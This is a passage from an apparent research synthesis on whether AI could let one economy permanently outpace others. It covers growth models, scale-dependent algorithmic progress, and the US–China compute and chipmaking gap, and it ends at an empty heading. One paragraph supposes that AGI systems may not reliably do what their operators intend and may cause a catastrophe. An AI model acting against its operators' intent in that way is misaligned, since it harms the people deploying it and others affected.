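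The lower limit for λx, −0.30, may understate how fast copying closes the technology gap. At that value the gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma based the limit on how fast ordinary research loses its value, and technology in the model covers the whole economy, which changes more slowly than AI training methods. But if the relevant technology is mostly AI, and the gap halves every six months, λx is about −1.4. The right-hand side of the reinvestment condition in the "development flywheel" case then rises from 0.02 to 0.14, which exceeds the 0.09 on the left, so the lead fades. Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for β and ρ, both 0 to 1, have no empirical basis.

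### When the follower tries to stop it

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows both its research and its reinvestment in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and limits on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

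Neither denial nor containment did much against self-improving technology. The strongest denial prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 11.5% of cases, and when it failed, it gave the follower little more than an extra year. The strongest containment prevented the gap in 0.8% of cases. Without self-improving technology, denial prevented the gap in 30% of cases at its weakest, 67.5% at medium strength and 93% at its strongest, while containment prevented it in at most 19%.

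The "development flywheel" numbers show why denial works so well there. Medium denial cuts β and μ by a fifth and makes the technology and hardware gaps leak faster, which lengthens the doubling time from 4.5 years to about 13. Strong denial lengthens it to more than a century. When λx is 0.3, however, even strong denial subtracts only 0.06, so the gap keeps growing almost as fast as before. Denial fails in this case partly because Sytsma allowed the policy to make only a small change. A follower that could take 0.3 off λx would succeed, though it is hard to think of a peaceful policy that would achieve this.

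Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving technology, where strong denial worked about 25% of the time if it began early and much less often later. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, so the follower had some time to find out what was happening. Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs, and a poorer follower with worse chips may not.

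### What the model leaves out

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, which removes one of the main limits on growth. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* illustrates this limit with hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. Similarly, as long as some tasks still need people, a leader that keeps adding chips gains less from each one. In the model in Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), a fully automated economy grows 18% a year, but one that automates three-quarters of the tasks people now do grows only 12.1%, and one that automates half of them 7.7%. An appendix to Sytsma's study drops the assumption of perfect substitution and finds that divergence is still possible. Feedback through deployment is weaker while humans do much of the work, and it approaches full strength only as AI takes over that work.

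The model also holds its coefficients constant for 20 years, which gives absurd results at extreme values. With λx at 0.5, a 1% lead in technology would grow over that period to a ratio of about 10^95. A real follower would presumably find more to copy as it fell further behind, and the leader would run into physical limits. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger with the size of the gap, the lead would level off at a very large but finite value. For a follower, a permanent fiftyfold gap may be as bad as one that never stops growing, but a permanent twofold gap would be much less serious.

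Sytsma also assumes that AGI systems reliably do what their operators intend. If they don't, the economy that deploys the most AI has the most to lose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this danger in another model of a leader and a follower, where each side risks a catastrophe and reduces that risk through its own safety research. The follower's risk begins only when its AI reaches a certain level of capability, so the leader faces the dangerous period first. A lead that looks self-reinforcing in Sytsma's equations could end in an accident, which might also harm the follower.

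### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma's two economies have no allies and hardly trade with each other. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks what happens when economies do have allies and trade with each other. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Davidson's argument starts from the fact that equal growth rates preserve ratios. After AGI, though, an economy could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output, so its growth rate might rise as it got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

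Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ its starting level and k a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Let two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger bloc has 69% of the total after ten years, 86% after 15 and 98% after sixteen and a half. Soon after that the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe a phase of growth but not the end of it. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

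If all other countries trade freely with one another, a country or alliance needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter, so a bloc of all other countries would be three times larger and would outgrow it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70% alone if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain.

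No country is self-sufficient, especially in advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that output might fall to a third of its previous level in every country. The leader would still have the same share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss. A leader that could credibly threaten to stop trading might even get terms that let it outgrow the others without carrying out the threat.

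Davidson takes the objection about diffusion most seriously. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers, who would use them to build new machines in Germany. Other countries would therefore have the new technology from the start. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort and would make everyone, including the leader, poorer in the short run.

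Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely route would be an American-led alliance extending today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought secrecy would be much easier than this, because once AI systems do the research, no human would know the secrets or be able to leak them.

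If growth eventually stops at some technological limit, followers can still catch up later. A leader could prevent that by using its temporary advantage to claim resources nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its position even after everyone had the same technology. This is probably the clearest case of a temporary lead becoming permanent, but also the hardest to test.

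Davidson considers a single company less likely to succeed than a country. The company might start with $1 trillion of factories and robots and have nine months before rivals caught up with its AI. Its physical capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, which is roughly $400 trillion. Davidson at first expected a doubling time of about a year after AGI and thought the company would probably fail, but later thought faster doubling more plausible.

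### How far diffusion closes gaps

Economists have traditionally expected gaps to close. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, poorer countries grow faster because capital earns more where it is scarce, and they can adopt technology that others have already paid to invent. The evidence is mixed. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) found that poorer countries had been slowly catching up since the mid-1990s. The same economists later published *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2026), and according to the post *Is GDP a kind of factory?*, they now think the trend has reversed. The post also reports the writer David Oks's view that much of the earlier catch-up came from China's demand for raw materials.

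Full automation might also weaken the forces behind catch-up. Poorer countries attract investment partly because they have many workers and few machines. If machines no longer need workers, this reason to invest disappears. Trammell argues in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?* that catch-up growth between rich and poor countries could end.

A technology can spread without making its users equally productive. According to the Center for Global Development, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poorer countries much sooner. Steamships took 131 years to get from England to Indonesia, while the personal computer took 11 to get from the United States to Vietnam. But over the same period, countries have come to differ more in how widely they use a technology after it arrives. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Relative Development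 and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) likewise find that countries have closed gaps in capital and schooling more readily than gaps in productivity.

This supports one of Sytsma's main points, that a follower can match the leader's best models and still fall behind in income because it deploys less AI and has less hardware. However, the evidence comes mostly from poor countries. China can build power stations and factories faster than most rich countries, and Sytsma thinks this could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models.

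Income gaps can become permanent even without any feedback from the lead itself. Latham-Proença's model assumes only that AI raises growth everywhere and that poorer countries get the same boost D years late. If the boost eventually reaches B, the gap caused by the delay widens until both sides are growing at the full rate and then stays at

ratio = e^(BD)

With a boost of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years, the ratio is e^1.6, or about 5. Nothing in the model closes the gap afterwards. Something similar happened after the Industrial Revolution. Latham-Proença points out in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* that Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The White House Council of Economic Advisers makes the same comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which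 also promotes the administration's policy of American dominance in AI.

The formula gives much smaller gaps for close rivals. If one country gets the same boost six months after another, its income ends up about 8% lower than it would have been without the delay, and a one-year delay lowers it by about 15%. A one-year delay would produce a hundredfold gap only if AI multiplied the leader's output by a hundred in a single year. An extreme and lasting gap between rivals as close as the United States and China would therefore require either feedback that lengthens the delay or growth far faster than in any of Latham-Proença's scenarios.

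## How far better methods depend on large amounts of compute

Economic models such as Sytsma's treat technology and hardware as separate gaps that a follower closes at separate speeds. This makes sense if a method is worth the same to everyone who learns it. But if developers need a lot of compute to find good methods or benefit from them, part of an apparent lead in methods is a lead in chips, and a follower who copies a method gets only some of its value. Researchers have looked for this dependence in experiments on small models, the papers that introduced well-known methods, and statistics on released models.

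### What small experiments can explain

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of language models had grown 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Their team included all three researchers who made the meek-models argument.

The most important invention of the period was the Transformer. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and keep a running summary of it. A Transformer compares each word directly with the words before it. Almost all leading language models since then, including DeepSeek-V3, have been modified Transformers.

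Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much worse the model performs. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced several components one at a time, including its rule for adjusting weights during training and its method of tracking word order. They then measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

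They also undid all the improvements at once, going back to an LSTM. The modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, although multiplying the gains measured separately gives 21.7. The improvements evidently overlap, so a laboratory that keeps finding small ones probably gains less than their product.

For inventions they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues used other researchers' estimates: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The combined factor is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

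### How a better exponent favours large developers

Small tests may undervalue some methods. In a second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers, Transformers close to the 2017 design, and LSTMs in a range of sizes. The largest had 29 million parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4, a harder target.

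They then fitted a scaling law to each design. With C as the number of training calculations, the laws for LSTMs and for the 2017-style Transformers are

LSTM: L(C) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067) + 1.9

Transformer: L(C) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089) + 1.9

The exponent determines how fast loss falls as compute grows. If both designs had the same exponent, switching to the Transformer would save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Because the Transformer's is larger, the saving grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs, as a multiple of the Transformer's:

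M(C) = 0.000077 × C^0.328

| Transformer's training compute | Its loss | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 calculations | 3.77 | about 62 times as much |
| 10^22 calculations | 2.73 | about 1,300 times as much |

A developer who uses 10^22 calculations therefore gains about 20 times as much from the switch as one who uses 10^18. The difference is much smaller between close rivals. A leader with four times the follower's compute gains 1.6 times as much (4^0.328), so its lead in effective compute, counted in LSTM calculations, grows from fourfold to 6.3-fold.

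However, the measured gap depends on the baseline. Once both developers use Transformers, it makes more sense to count in Transformer calculations, and the lead is then still fourfold. The baseline can also change the measured rate of progress. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with ordinary Transformers. So a scale-dependent method doesn't keep widening the gap between a leader and a follower once both use it. Its main effect is that a small developer gains less by copying the method and a large developer gains more by keeping it secret.

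The study's other scale-dependent improvement was a rule for dividing compute between training a larger model and using more text. An influential rule from 2020 recommended making the model 5.4 times larger and the text only 1.9 times longer for each tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. Following the 2020 rule wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones.

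Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 calculations. At that scale, the Transformer contributes a factor of 352 under the old budget rule, the new rule contributes another 3.7, and all other inventions together contribute 2.6. (The fitted laws above assume the new rule, so the table combines the first two factors.) The product is about 3,360, which is about a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000 they had set out to explain.

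The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 calculations, so the estimate extends the curves by a factor of at least 10,000. If the difference between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised the first version of the study for extrapolating so far. LSTMs might also scale better than these experiments suggest, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

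There is less evidence about inventions since the Transformer. The modern and 2017-style designs scaled almost identically, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. Mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues counted as a fixed factor of two, may be another scale-dependent method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts keeps growing with compute. The gain was 7-fold for 10^22 calculations in one study and 20-fold for only 10^20 in the other. Some methods favour small developers. In another study that Forethought cites, filtering out poor training text helped developers with little compute, but with enough compute it was better to keep everything.

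### Cheap to find, expensive to use

A method that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute inventors used to develop 36 pretraining methods that went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models behind them. These models were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail.

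For each of 36 methods, Barnett added up the calculations in all the original paper's experiments and noted how fast the hardware was. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 calculations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the methods took almost no calculations to test, because they only reorganise the work and produce mathematically identical results. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. For example, the paper on ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over many chips, used hardware almost 600 times as fast as the Transformer paper's machine.

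Among the methods that needed substantial computation, the amount of computation required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year, but speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were spending more on experiments as well as benefiting from cheaper chips.

Barnett then asked which of these methods researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. They could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and also about half with no more than eight H100s, the Nvidia chips used for many of the best models of 2023 and 2024. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10^24 calculations and about 1,000 H100s to develop. That is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

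Barnett concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research. Barnett favours slowing AI development, but the finding counts against trying to do so by restricting compute alone.

The Transformer would easily have fit under both caps. Yet on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a developer with 10^18 calculations would have got only about a twentieth of the efficiency gain available to a developer with 10^22. Barnett counts methods without weighing how much each one helps, so the sample can't capture this difference. A country under a strict cap might therefore make half the discoveries but get far less than half the benefit.

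Finding the new budget rule, by contrast, took a lot of compute. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because exposing it required a series of very large runs.

Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers used more compute than the totals show. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and they might have managed with less. The sample excludes any work that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did not publish.

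### Whether small tests predict large gains

A follower with few chips can copy a published method without testing it. If the leader keeps its methods secret, the follower has to find its own, and its few chips limit it to small experiments. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that small experiments often aren't a good guide to how the most valuable methods perform at large scale.

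Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 about a tenth of the original size. Together, three methods that work at every scale gave a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training. Its inventors had also tested it mostly on small models, where memory is rarely short, and its value became clear only as models grew. Methods that need scale can give gains of 10-fold to 50-fold or more, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to them.

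That share is based on very few cases. Nearly all the scale-dependent methods the team found were the Transformer and some of its derivatives. Gundlach and colleagues' result also depends mostly on the Transformer, so the two studies are largely evidence about the same invention.

Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson answers that an experiment now considered small at the leading laboratories may use a few hundred H100s. That is far fewer than a frontier training run uses, but far more than most independent researchers can afford, and it may be enough to show which methods will work at scale.

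A reply on LessWrong to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* argues that if a method's gain grows predictably with scale, careful small experiments could reveal it even when the method looks useless at first. Gundlach and colleagues' own work supports this, since they detected the Transformer's steeper curve in three days with eight old Nvidia chips. But they knew what to look for, unlike a researcher choosing among hundreds of untested ideas.

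More compute makes it easier to choose between methods. Forethought points out that at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. At small scale, a good new method may lose to an old one that researchers have spent years tuning. A laboratory with many chips can therefore run more experiments and needs less skill to interpret them.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that a follower doesn't need to match the leader's compute to benefit from better methods. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Meta used about 30.8 million hours on H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model. According to Josephson, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so less than a tenth of Meta's chip-hours was evidently enough to benefit from them. Josephson still expects export controls to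 slow the discovery of major methods, but not to stop progress. Controls would probably have to push a rival's compute well below what DeepSeek had in 2024 to take away most of the value of known methods.

### What released models show

Experiments can isolate one method at a time, but only in small models. Statistics on released models cover the full range of sizes, at the cost of comparing models that differ in many ways at once. For their study of 809 models, Mertens and colleagues estimated the equation

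ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which makes gains near 0% or 100% comparable with gains in the middle. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score of 30% to about 49%. The period term captures progress that reached every developer, and the developer term captures what each company does better or worse than the small developers who serve as the baseline. The remainder belongs to the individual model.

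Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, developers' own techniques 14% and shared progress about 7%. Almost half remains unexplained. The results differ when Mertens and colleagues compare particular models. The first column of numbers below tracks the best model, from Llama 2 70B at 30% to GPT-4.5 at 85%. The second tracks the smallest model from a major developer to score above 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

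| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues find that compute alone accounts for more than all of the improvement at the frontier, and the share of the best model's performance that they attribute to compute rose from 77% to 88%. Below the frontier, the share they attribute to compute fell by about 27%, and better technique made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. A country that wants an adequate model can therefore rely much more on technique than one that wants the best.

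The frontier result is less solid than it looks because Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. The −1.3 in the table implies that GPT-4.5 used compute about 44 times less efficiently, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did by Meta's. That may be true, but the figure could also result from an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute that is far too high. Compute is still the main driver of frontier progress when models with outside estimates are dropped, but this also removes the most advanced models.

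The estimated effect of compute also depends on which models are included. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute explains about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or roughly 70%. Compute is still the largest contributor, but technique could explain considerably more of the gap than under the previous estimate.

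The equation can't directly identify scale-dependent methods, because it assumes that a better technique multiplies compute by the same factor in every model. If a method works better at scale, the equation attributes the extra gain to compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the value of compute changed over the three periods in their data and found no significant difference. So there is no sign that a new method as scale-dependent as the Transformer spread through the field between late 2022 and early 2025. However, they left out reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. When they added the ten they had, frontier progress depended less on scale.

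The estimates also depend on the test used. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the estimate for shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between a company's more and less efficient models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Compute still accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance.

### Why estimates of progress range from 3-fold to 10-fold

The estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year is lower than the 10-fold estimate partly because it covers only pretraining. The 10-fold estimate covers all training and is Epoch AI's best guess, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

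Researchers also use different calculations. One approach picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. With only a few models at each level, this can produce absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Another approach fits an equation to many models at once, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did with funding from Google DeepMind. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

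capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. The average across three generations of Llama was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Among the models with the best algorithms for their time, it fell by a factor of about nine each year.

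The sixfold estimate is very sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20, and including statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. If compute contributes less to capability, better algorithms must account for more of the progress.

In the equation, better algorithms also save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that new algorithms might also change k, in which case compute requirements could fall faster at 10^25 calculations than at 10^21. They had too little data to test this, so the Rosetta Stone estimate is not evidence for or against scale dependence.

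A related problem is that the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold relied on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best methods, the effects of chips and methods are hard to separate using such data. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Methods alone may improve much more slowly than any of these figures imply. Epoch AI notes that tenfold growth a year would mean a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs aren't very different. Excluding the Transformer itself and the new budget rule, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from core training methods since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author has no experience of training language models and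 calls the estimate rough.

As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost in 2019. The author guesses that the saving comes from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. Excluding the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, and data is the largest part of it.

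If core methods improve by only 30% a year, keeping them secret for six months is worth as much as having 1.14 times the compute, compared with 1.7 times if they improve 3-fold a year. Most of the advantage attributed to clever algorithms would then come from data or scale. Epoch AI thinks data and scale both matter, and notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. To the extent that data is responsible, a follower's access to good data may matter more than its access to chips, although developers now produce some of that data by running models, which also takes compute.

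### Reinforcement learning and research with few chips

There is the least evidence for reinforcement learning, the most important training method of recent years. Nobody has published a curve comparable to the Transformer's that shows how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Developers have also disclosed little about how much compute they use for it.

Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because training strengthens successful attempts, so a small model that fails every task learns nothing. Several studies have found that small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones. But a follower could start from a strong open model, so it may not need to do the expensive pretraining itself.

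All the historical evidence also comes from a period when leading developers were rapidly adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what extreme scale dependence would mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help as long as A is smaller than T. After that they do nothing until the developer gets more compute, so a rival with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress, however good its researchers were.

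But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that methods may suit large scale because developers were scaling up compute. A company that expects ten times the compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work well at that scale, and little reason to look for ones that get the most out of a small training run. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for and find different methods. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

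Barnett likewise thinks that strong limits on compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. Export controls might have this effect in China, where developers have more reason to save compute than their American competitors do. No one knows how much they could gain this way, because no leading developer has yet worked for years with a fixed amount of compute.

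## The American lead in chips and what could end it

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. Published figures for the gap vary between about 3 to 1 and 16 to 1, mostly because they measure different things.

### Why the published ratios differ

Counting chips gives the lowest ratio. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. China's total included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules.

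Researchers usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak calculations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before an American ban in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates these chips to only about 220,000 H100s. A simple count of chips therefore makes China look much stronger than it is.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had 75% of the total performance of known AI supercomputers, five times China's 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such data cover only verified Chinese systems and should be read as lower bounds, so the true gap may be smaller.

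Customs and production records show a wider gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is about 7 to 1, the same ratio that Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

But a chip's location doesn't show who owns or uses it, because American companies also own chips abroad and Chinese companies rent chips there. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's other estimates imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, so these five companies had nearly 16 million, 13 times the roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made. Adding the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks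 smugglers brought into China lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit concerned about AI risk, puts the ratio at 16 to 1. The figure is from late 2026, after American companies had spent another year receiving far more new chips than Chinese ones. Tenfold is a reasonable middle value for rough calculations.

National totals are a poor guide to how much compute a single laboratory can use. At the end of 2025, the American laboratory xAI had about as much compute as smugglers had ever brought into China, which was about a third of China's total. CSIS argued that China could make up for a low total by concentrating its chips, because it needs only one laboratory at the frontier. CSIS thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest in America at the time, and could probably keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or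 500,000.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia suggests that concentrating chips is hard. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, signs of cooling and company statements to estimate that the site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, almost three years after workers began clearing the land. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, growing only about 1.4-fold a year. There may be larger Chinese sites that nobody has identified, but this one has not kept up with the American clusters.

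### What Huawei would have to replace

The American lead depends on companies in several countries. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind made by stacking memory chips. It comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

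China has access to only part of this chain. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI examined whether Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could catch up with Nvidia by 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

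Designers can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of usable pieces is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, come out usable. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre pieces would, which is close to the largest size a machine can print. The formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre pieces in Huawei's 2025 AI chip and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre pieces in its 2026 one. Huawei probably made them smaller for this reason, and so gave up some performance to get more working chips.

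Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but with less than 4% of the total computing power. The gap in new production is much wider than the gap in existing stocks because China's stock includes many foreign chips.

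Even Huawei's 2026 output depends heavily on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled just before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but according to the Hindustan Times, only a fifth of the output is usable.

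With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into how much more memory Nvidia has and how much more compute it gets out of each gigabyte:

| | Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | about 200-fold |
| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | about 100-fold |

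In this forecast, China's memory makers close most of the first gap, but Nvidia's better chips cancel much of the gain. Even if Huawei somehow smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Software widens the gap further. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei has had more success connecting very large numbers of weak chips. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, compared with the 72 that Nvidia links most closely in its current racks. Such systems may not come near their combined theoretical speed if distant chips have to communicate a lot, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell.

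In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories devote 18 times as much capacity to high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips by 2030, which would partly make up for SMIC's older machines, but Nvidia expects to do the same in 2028 with denser layers.

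Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking have been wrong before. CSIS notes that in 2022 SMIC made chips that experts had thought it couldn't make. CSIS also repeated reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and aimed for volume production by 2027, whereas Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have such machines until after 2030. Having them early would remove the limit on transistor density, but Huawei would still need memory.

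### American chips by other routes

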